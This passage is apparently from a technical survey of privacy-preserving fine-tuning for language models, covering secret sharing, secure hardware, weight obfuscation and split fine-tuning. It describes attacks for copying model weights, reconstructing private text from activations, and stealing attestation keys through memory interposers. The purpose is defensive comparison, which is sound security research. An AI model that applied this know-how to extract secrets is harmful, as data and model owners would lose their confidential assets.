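Someone still has to decrypt the total of the clients' updates. In the security argument for FedShield-LLM, a trusted party holds the private key, but in the experiments the server used that key to decrypt the total and test the model. A server with the key could also decrypt each client's update. Like secure aggregation, this kind of encryption doesn't help when there is only one data owner.

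### How secret sharing works

In secure multi-party computation, the parties usually split each secret number into random-looking shares. If they keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, the data owner can split the activation 5 into 37 and 68, which add up to 105 and leave a remainder of 5. The model owner can split the weight 3 into 90 and 13 in the same way. Each party gets one share of each number, and a single share reveals nothing about the number.

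To add the two numbers, each party adds its own shares. One gets 27, the other gets 81, and together these make 108, or 8. Multiplication requires some preparation. Beforehand, a dealer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 4, and gives the parties shares of 2, 4 and their product, 8. Then:

1. The parties subtract the dealer's numbers from the secrets, using their shares, and reveal the differences: 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 4 = −1. Neither party knows the 2 or the 4, so the differences don't reveal the secrets.
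2. Each party uses its shares of 2, 4 and 8 to calculate its share of 8 + 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1). The two shares add up to 15, which is 5 × 3.

The parties have to exchange messages for every such multiplication, although they can send many at once. Functions such as softmax take several rounds of messages.

Each owner sees only its own secret shares, which look random, and its agreed output. The more efficient protocols assume that both owners follow the rules. When the owners are the two parties, neither has a reason to give the other its shares, but each must trust the dealer not to help the other. The model's design usually remains visible, and so does the length of each text unless the data owner pads it. The finished model can still leak training text through its answers.

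### What fine-tuning on shares costs

*PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the traffic with function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits a function instead of a value. To square the secret number 5, for example, the parties might add a random mask of 20 and reveal only the sum, 25. They can then use shares of 20 and 20² to calculate the square as 25² − 2 × 25 × 20 + 20² = 25. This takes half as much traffic as ordinary multiplication.

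On BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, one training step on 64 texts took 3.1 seconds and used 622 megabytes of traffic. Less exact rounding reduced this to 1.0 seconds and 87 megabytes. Accuracy on film reviews was 86.8% without protection, 84.8% with exact rounding and 83.2% with less exact rounding.

PriFFT has low overhead because it hides only a small part of the model. It trains the last two components, the pooler and the classifier, and splits only those into shares. The client holds all the other layers unprotected. The server learns the sum of the clients' gradients, so if there is only one client, it learns that client's gradient.

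*SecP-Tuning* (2025) aims to hide the developer's weights, the data and the tuned parameters. It avoids calculating gradients by trying 20 candidate prompts in each step and comparing their results, but this gives the data owner the model's scores.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a data owner can use such intermediate results to copy the part of the model being trained. In this setting, the base model is public and the provider's LoRA update is secret. The data owner fits its own LoRA update to reproduce the values it received. For protocols that reveal activations, one batch of 32 film-review sentences was enough to produce a copy that agreed with the provider's model on 99.2% of test inputs.

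If the data owner receives only scores, it has to add public sentences to its batches to make a good copy. On three of the four tasks, the best copies from each protocol agreed with the provider's model at least 93.9% of the time, but a model trained on the data owner's own examples already agreed up to 92.2% of the time. The evidence of a leak is clearer on the fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where copies agreed 83% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 72% for the data owner's own model.

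VeilTune therefore runs the whole training step on shares, including the gradients and the optimiser. It reveals only the final LoRA update, which goes to the provider. The table compares VeilTune with SecP-Tuning and with training all the weights on shares, using RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights. The time and traffic are for a full training run on film reviews over a fast local network. The figures for the other two methods come from different hardware.

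| | VeilTune | SecP-Tuning | All weights on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (hours) | 2.5 | 8.8 | 65.9 |
| Traffic per party (terabytes) | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.4 |
| Accuracy on film reviews (%) | 86.4 | 88.1 | 85.4 |
| Average accuracy on four tasks (%) | 82.2 | 76.9 | 80.5 |

Without protection, the same LoRA training averaged 83.2%, so VeilTune loses only one percentage point. But it transferred 3.9 terabytes of data to train on 32 sentences averaging 17 tokens. Each step transferred 26 gigabytes and took 60 seconds on the local network, or 11 minutes on a slower connection like one between two organisations. For reviews of about 100 tokens, a training run on the local network took 11.8 hours and transferred 20.5 terabytes.

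Large products sometimes cause rounding failures that would ruin training. VeilTune detects these failures and discards the affected step without revealing which one. It discarded about 10% of steps on the shortest texts and half on the longest, with little effect on accuracy.

A proprietary language model would be much harder to protect this way. VeilTune is efficient partly because the base weights are public, so multiplying by them requires no messages. Xie and colleagues also tested only classification, where the loss depends on one position in each text rather than on every token of an answer.

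### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read what is inside. Remote attestation lets the two owners check from a distance which program is running there:

1. The owners review a fine-tuning program and agree to use it.
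2. A host, such as a cloud company, starts the program in the TEE. The processor calculates a checksum of the program.
3. The processor signs the checksum and a new public key for the program, using a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
4. Each owner verifies the signature and compares the checksum with that of the program it reviewed.
5. Each owner encrypts its secret so that only this program can read it, and sends it.

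The program then trains the model and releases only the agreed output. Neither owner sees the other's secret, and the host sees the memory in encrypted form. The owners have to trust the manufacturer, the program and the host's physical security. Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that it has no bugs. The host can still see roughly how large the model is and how long each step takes. The finished model can leak as much about the training data as it would after any other training.

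Secure hardware is far faster than cryptography. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost normal speed, and most of the extra time goes into encrypting the data that moves between the GPU and the main processor. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, the company Phala Network measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries, and close to zero for large models. The slowdown might be larger for fine-tuning if the model is spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

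The main weakness of secure hardware is physical access. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone connects a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. The affected chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to recover secret attestation keys. With such a key, a dishonest host can make an unprotected machine look like a secure one, so the owners would send it their secrets. TEE.fail affected recent Intel and AMD server chips and undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs that rely on those chips.

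Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Whichever owner hosts the TEE therefore has the physical access it would need to attack the other's weights or data. A cloud company with a guarded data centre and no interest in either is a safer host.

### ObfuscaTune: disguising most of the model

Many TEEs are too small or slow for a large language model. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps only a small part of the model in the TEE and runs the rest in disguised form on an ordinary GPU. The model owner sends the model, and the data owner sends the data, to the TEE, which belongs to an honest-but-curious cloud provider.

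The disguise relies on the fact that a matrix and its inverse cancel out. If *x* holds the activations, *W* the weights and *R* a random invertible matrix, then

(*xR*)(*R*⁻¹*W*) = *xW*

Suppose *x* is (5, 10) and *W* is a single column, (2, 1), so *xW* is 20. Let *R* have the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The TEE sends the GPU the disguised activations (11, 2) and the disguised weights (2, −1). The GPU calculates 11 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 20 without receiving the original numbers.

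The TEE disguises the large attention and feed-forward matrices in this way, and keeps the embedding, normalisation and output layers inside itself. In each layer, the TEE disguises the activations, the GPU multiplies them by the disguised weights, and the TEE removes any disguise left on the output. The TEE also calculates the loss.

The random matrices have to be rotations, like *R* in the example. Other matrices stretch some vectors and shrink others, so rounding errors grow from layer to layer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) after LoRA fine-tuning.

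| Method | Web questions | OpenBookQA | PIQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 32.4 | 34.2 | 74.1 | 93.5 |
| ObfuscaTune with rotations | 32.6 | 33.2 | 73.9 | 93.6 |
| ObfuscaTune with arbitrary random matrices | 0.0 | 14.8 | 52.5 | 20.5 |
| Offsite-tuning | 19.9 | 28.2 | 73.6 | 93.2 |

With rotations, ObfuscaTune hardly changes the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning took 1.5 times as long as usual for the smallest GPT-2 model and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL. Frikha and colleagues used a second ordinary GPU in place of a real TEE, so these times don't include any slowdown from secure hardware.

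The paper emphasises that only about 5% of GPT2-XL's parameters stay in the TEE. But the TEE also has to apply and remove the rotations, and each rotation is a large matrix multiplication. If the feed-forward layers work like the attention layers, the TEE does about one multiplication for every three on the ordinary GPU.

### Whether the disguise is secure

Frikha and colleagues did not test any attacks on ObfuscaTune. They argue that the cloud provider can't calculate the weights or activations, because infinitely many combinations would produce the same numbers. This holds for an attacker with no other information, but the GPU also has the queries, keys and values (the three sets of vectors that attention works with), which come out of the multiplication undisguised. A model owner that got them from the cloud provider could use its own weights to calculate the data owner's activations,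 so the data owner has to trust the model owner and the cloud provider not to work together.

Rotations also preserve lengths and angles. In the example, (5, 10) and (11, 2) both have a squared length of 125. The cloud provider can therefore see how similar any two activation vectors are, or any two columns of *W*. Frikha and colleagues propose replacing the random matrices regularly, for instance every hour, but new rotations preserve the same lengths and angles.

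Later attacks on related schemes show how useful such leftovers can be. These schemes protect a model on a customer's device, where a TEE disguises the weights before sending them to the device's GPU. The attacker is the device's owner. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines seven published schemes. All of them disguise a weight matrix by some combination of reordering its columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank matrix. These operations are popular because the TEE can undo them with little computation.

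None of them hides the directions of the columns well. For example, scaling the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which points the same way. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the public model has a column with nearly the same direction, perhaps (3.1, 3.9), and the attacker can match the two. The attack by Zhou and colleagues uses this as follows:

1. It compares several disguised versions of the same matrix to find which columns correspond.
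2. It uses four of these versions to calculate the low-rank matrix and subtract it.
3. It matches the columns with those of the public model, then corrects the remaining errors by fine-tuning on a small amount of data, at most 1% of the original training set.

The attack accurately copied models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Some schemes change the disguise regularly for extra protection, but this gives the attacker the different versions it needs. Zhou and colleagues propose two stronger disguising operations. With these, the copies were on average only as accurate as an attacker could make them just by querying the model. The researchers tested the operations only against their existing attack and don't claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

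Other researchers have attacked individual schemes. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, one of the seven. ArrowCloak adds multiples of a shared vector to the weights to change their directions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks a system that saves time by building its noise from a fixed set of vectors. The attacker works out which directions the noise can take, filters them out, and recovers the weights one layer at a time.

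Zhou and colleagues did not examine ObfuscaTune, and their attack would not work on it directly, because a rotation changes the direction of every column. But if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker can look for the rotation that best maps the public weights onto the disguised ones. This is a standard problem with a known solution, and GPT2-XL's attention layers provide 4,800 columns from which to find a rotation in 1,600 dimensions. The attacker could then remove the disguise from both the weights and the activations. A model trained from scratch in secret would be harder to attack, because there are no public weights to compare it with. Nobody seems to have tested either case.

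## Whether both secrets can be protected at once

In split fine-tuning, the two owners have to agree where to cut the model, and any change to the cut that helps one seems to harm the other. If the data owner runs more layers, its text goes through more computation before the model owner sees the activations, so the text should be harder to recover. But the data owner gets the weights of every layer it runs, and the fewer layers stay hidden, the easier they should be to copy.

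Li and colleagues, who developed the extraction attacks on split federated learning, measured both risks on an image classifier. Putting more of the layers on the server made the clients' stolen copies of the model less accurate, but it also made the server's reconstructions of the clients' images closer to the originals.

This result comes from a small image network. Whether it carries over to language models depends on how much protection the data owner gains from each extra layer and how much the model owner loses. It also depends on whether the owners can protect their secrets without moving the cut.

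### How much extra layers protect the data

Dong, Meng and colleagues (*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2025) tried to recover 479 short instructions from the activations of LLaMA2-chat-7B at different depths. Their attacker knows the exact weights of the layers before the cut, an advantage over a model owner who knows only the original weights.

Like BiSR's activation matching, the attack searches for embeddings that reproduce the observed activations. In deeper layers, the gradients used in this search became enormous, so the researchers added a version that builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors and limits each vector's contribution. This keeps the search stable.

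| Layers before the cut (of 32) | Search | Token overlap (F1, 0 to 100) | Texts recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 88 | 53 |
| 8 | Direct | 88 | 6 |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 83 | 48 |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 69 | 32 |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 75 | 27 |
| 32 | Basis vectors | 56 | 4 |

The data owner's protection grows only slowly with depth. Even after 24 of the 32 layers, the attack recovered more than a quarter of the texts without an error. Token overlap was also higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. Dong and colleagues could not fully explain this, but suspect that the search behaves differently at the two depths. That fits the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different texts always produce different activations. Deep layers still contain the information, and a better search may find it.

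The attack also works on long texts. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, it recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an overlap of 87.

In practice, data owners hold far fewer layers. Gu and colleagues varied how many of Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers the data owner held. When the data owner held six layers at each end instead of three, the score of the researchers' PIDI attack fell from 0.95 to 0.62 for prompts, but only from 0.95 to 0.83 for answers. The model owner could still read most of the text in the model's answers.

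Running more layers also takes more computing power. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the position of the cut determines how much memory the data owner needs and strongly affects training time and energy use. A data owner that could run three-quarters of the model might not need split fine-tuning, except to respect the model owner's wishes.

### What each extra layer costs the model owner

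The model owner is certain to lose some secrecy if the data owner runs more of the layers. Each transformer layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 200 million weights, so a data owner that runs 11 layers instead of four receives another 1.4 billion exact weights, which the model owner can't take back.

The remaining layers may also become easier to copy. In Li and colleagues' tests with 1,000 training images, holding six of the 11 layers raised the accuracy of a copy from 50% to 91%, and holding three more added only about one percentage point.

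The benefit depends on the task. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, the copies were about ten percentage points less accurate than the original even when the server hid only two layers or blocks of a MobileNetV2 network.

Nobody seems to have made these measurements on a language model. Researchers usually test cuts on LLaMA2 that hide 21 to 28 of its 32 layers, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the copies were poor when most of the layers were hidden. If language models behave similarly, moving the cut within this range might not make extraction much easier. The model owner would then lose mainly the layers it hands over, which is still a lot to give up for the modest protection the data owner gets.

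### Protecting the data without moving the cut

Changing the cut alone cannot avoid the conflict, but the data owner can also change what it sends. The table shows the results at each cut when Gu and colleagues added their defence, ADMI. The private texts were questions about company filings.

| Layers the data owner holds (of 28) | PIDI's score without a defence | PIDI's score with ADMI | Task score with ADMI |
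|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With ADMI, the attack failed at every cut. A data owner with six layers and this defence was much safer than one with 12 layers and no defence, so both secrets were better protected. But ADMI also weakened the model, lowering the task score from 0.56 by about 15% with six layers and 8% with eight.

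The gradients need protection too, but protecting them may make the model only slightly worse. In *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, training runs passed a privacy test on the activations but failed once the test included the gradients. Limiting the size of each row of the gradient and adding noise stopped this leak and raised perplexity by only about 1%. The experiments left out five classes of attack, including those that combine observations from many training steps.

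These results show that the cut does not determine the balance between protecting the model and protecting the data, at least against known attacks. An attacker that adapts to the defence may do better.

Hiding the data can also make the weights harder to guard. If the model owner can't read what it receives, it can't tell whether a batch came from a hospital's letters or from text chosen to help copy the body. PrivPair, the defence in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, gives the data owner a legitimate reason to send public text through the body and train on the outputs, which is much the same as what it would do to train a substitute for the body.

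### Comparing arrangements: GuardedTuning

Shi and colleagues compared several arrangements on the open model OPT-1.3B. In all of them, the data owner holds the first two and last two of the model's 24 layers. Three are their own designs, which they call GuardedTuning:

- **Online** is split fine-tuning with two protections. A penalty discourages activations that are too closely related to the embeddings, and both parties round the numbers they send.
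- **Gradfree** trains only the tail. The data owner therefore sends no gradients, and protects its activations by rounding them.
- **Offline** resembles offsite-tuning, but the data owner keeps the trained layers. When it uses the model, it sends activations to the real body.

The penalty is a version of NoPeek's distance correlation that compares the angles between vectors. It does little at the start of training, so Shi and colleagues added the rounding. The rounding moves each number below the 99th percentile to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced levels and leaves the largest 1% unchanged. If the smallest number is −10 and the 99th percentile is 15.5, the levels are 0.1 apart, so 0.234 becomes 0.2.

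The table shows the results for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The attack is BiSR, and its scores are in ROUGE-L on the 100-point scale. Without fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 23.4%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) | Attack score in training | Attack score in use | Original layers the data owner holds | Data sent in training (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split fine-tuning | 31.4 | 89.4 | 84.6 | 4 | 15.2 |
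| Offsite-tuning | 29.1 | No activations to attack | 100 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Online GuardedTuning | 30.7 | 37.7 | 30.1 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Gradfree GuardedTuning | 28.2 | 34.7 | 32.9 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Offline GuardedTuning | 29.0 | No activations to attack | 30.4 | 12 | 2.6 |

The 12 layers include the eight in the emulator, assuming the model owner left them unaltered. The score of 100 for offsite-tuning means the model owner receives the prompts as plain text.

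Online GuardedTuning cut the attack's score by more than half without giving the data owner any more layers. It still gained 7.3 percentage points over the untuned model, compared with 8.0 for plain split fine-tuning. Gradfree gained only 4.8 points and was hardly more private than Online. These differences are small. OpenBookQA's test set has only 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions.

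Offline GuardedTuning protects the training text best, because the data owner sends nothing computed from that text during training. But the model owner gives up half of the model's layers instead of a sixth, which Shi and colleagues describe as a sacrifice of model privacy. Protecting one secret therefore still weakens the protection of the other, though the trade-off now involves the emulator instead of the cut.

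The amount of data sent depends on the task and the model. With a larger dataset of everyday practical questions, plain split fine-tuning sent 326 GB and Online sent 86 GB. Offline still sent 2.6 GB because it transfers the layers only once. But with the larger model OPT-6.7B on OpenBookQA, Offline sent more than Online (16.8 GB versus 12.4 GB) because the emulator was bigger.

### What the GuardedTuning figures leave untested

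Shi and colleagues do not describe an attacker that adapts to their defences. The model owner knows how the rounding works and receives the scale with each message, so it could round the activations of its own auxiliary text in the same way and train an inversion model on them.

Gradfree may be especially vulnerable, because the head never changes and the model owner knows its exact weights. The owner could run each token in the vocabulary through the head, round the result, and look for a match. This would recover the text one token at a time, unless rounding gives different tokens the same result.

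The penalty may also protect less than it appears to. The original NoPeek did little to stop BiSR in the PrivPair tests, where the attacker knew the head's current weights. The attacker in Shi and colleagues' study knew only the original weights. The angle-based version may be better, but part of its apparent strength could come from being tested against this weaker attacker.

The tests during use also cover only attacks on the activations that leave the head. They omit the attack PIDI uses on answers through the original tail.

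Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including rounding, against their own attacks. They found that none could stop their black-box attack, which does not need the model's weights, without greatly harming the model's performance.

### PISA and Split Adaptation

*PISA*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to protect both the data and the model. It combines three techniques to recover the performance that privacy protection costs:

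- Before fine-tuning, the server's part of the model learns to cope with the distortions that privacy protection introduces.
- During fine-tuning, the data owner uses its clean local text to restore useful information that the protection removed.
- An adjustment to the gradients helps the data owner's small local model learn as much as possible.

Under strict privacy limits, PISA performed 23.0% better on GLUE, a benchmark of sentence-classification tasks, than a method that puts data privacy first. If the other method scored 60, PISA would score about 74 if the gain is relative, or 83 if it is in percentage points. Either way, the result measures usefulness and doesn't show how well an attack on the text or the weights would do.

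In PISA's threat model, the data owner also seems to own the secret model. The abstract describes data holders who use outside computers to build proprietary models, and it criticises other methods because they keep the model's parameters on a remote server. If so, PISA protects one party's model and data from the server. That is useful to a company that rents computing power, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between a vendor with secret weights and a hospital with secret letters.

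*Split Adaptation for Pre-trained Vision Transformers* addresses this conflict for image models. The model owner shares only the front part of its model, with the weights there replaced by low-precision versions. The data owner adds noise to this front part and to the vectors it produces. Low precision hides the exact weights, but the data owner still gets much of the front part's capabilities, because the front part has to extract useful features from images.

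### Whether weight secrecy is measured or assumed

Researchers usually test data privacy with attacks but infer from the design that the weights are secret. In the experiments on ADMI and PrivPair, attackers try to recover text, while the body of the model counts as protected because the model owner never sends it. Shi and colleagues count the layers that the data owner receives. They also suggest that an emulator that performs poorly may pose less risk, but tuning can recover much of the lost performance.

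Li and colleagues are an exception, because they attacked both the weights and the data, but they tested only image classifiers.

When a study of a language model reports that a method protects both sides, it has usually shown that certain attacks on the text failed and that the data owner did not receive the hidden layers, without testing whether the data owner could copy them. A fair test would have each side attack the other under the same cut, defence and amount of traffic. The model owner would attack the text with full knowledge of the defence, and the data owner would train a substitute for the hidden layers on the replies it received.

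### How using the tuned model reopens the leak

Arrangements that protect the training text may still expose the text the data owner later sends to the tuned model. Offsite-tuning is the clearest case, because the model owner sees no activations during training but can read every prompt and answer once the trained layers are back in its model.

For many organisations, these prompts are as sensitive as the training data. If a hospital trains a model on 5,000 referral letters and then uses it to summarise 50 new letters a day, after 100 days it will have sent the model owner another 5,000 letters. The protection during training would then mostly have delayed the exposure of letters like these.

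If the data owner keeps the trained head and tail after training, as in Offline GuardedTuning, the model owner receives activations instead of text. But these activations can be easier to attack than those sent during training, because the head no longer changes and the model owner can collect activations from the same function for months. PIDI is designed for this stage.

Shuffling the activations is not enough to protect the data. *Hidden No More* (2025) describes an attack that recovers prompts almost perfectly when a third party runs the model on shuffled activations. Researchers had believed that reversing such shuffling was infeasible.

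Using the model also gives the data owner more replies that it can use to train a substitute for the body. The owners therefore need to agree on rules for using the model as well as for training it, such as a limit on the number of queries and a date when access ends.

These risks to the prompts may not matter if only the training text is secret. If the prompts are secret too, the data owner needs either the whole finished model on its own machines or a defence that works for as long as the model is used.

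### Choosing an arrangement

Before choosing an arrangement, the data owner should check whether a public model would do the job almost as well. If so, the data owner could train and use that model on its own machines, and there would be no secret weights to protect.

Otherwise, the choice depends on whether the other party is merely curious or might cheat, which secret matters more, and how much of the model the data owner can run. In the table, "malicious" includes a model owner that alters the weights or sends false gradients, and a data owner that sends queries designed to copy the model.

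| Main threat | Secret that matters more | What the data owner can run | Arrangement | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious model owner | Data | The whole model | The model owner sends the weights under a licence, and the data owner keeps the result | All the weights |
| Malicious model owner | Data | The whole model | The same, but the data owner counts the loss only on answers and lets no outsiders send prompts | All the weights |
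| Curious model owner | Training data, more than later prompts | About half of the model | Offline GuardedTuning | The layers in the adapter and emulator; later prompts and answers, through the activations |
| Curious parties on both sides | Both about equally | A few layers | Split fine-tuning with a defence such as ADMI, after a warm-up on public text | The text, if the attacker adapts; the body's behaviour, through its replies |
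| Curious or malicious data owner | Weights | Little or nothing | The data owner uploads its text to a service that returns only text and limits queries | All the training text and prompts; the model's behaviour, through its answers |
| Malicious party on either side | Both | Little or nothing | A neutral host trains and runs the model in secure hardware, using a program that both owners have checked | Both secrets, if someone breaks the hardware; whatever the answers reveal |
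| Malicious party on either side, and no host that both trust | Both | Any amount | No practical arrangement for a large model; cryptographic training may suit a small one if its protocol covers malicious parties | Whatever the answers reveal |
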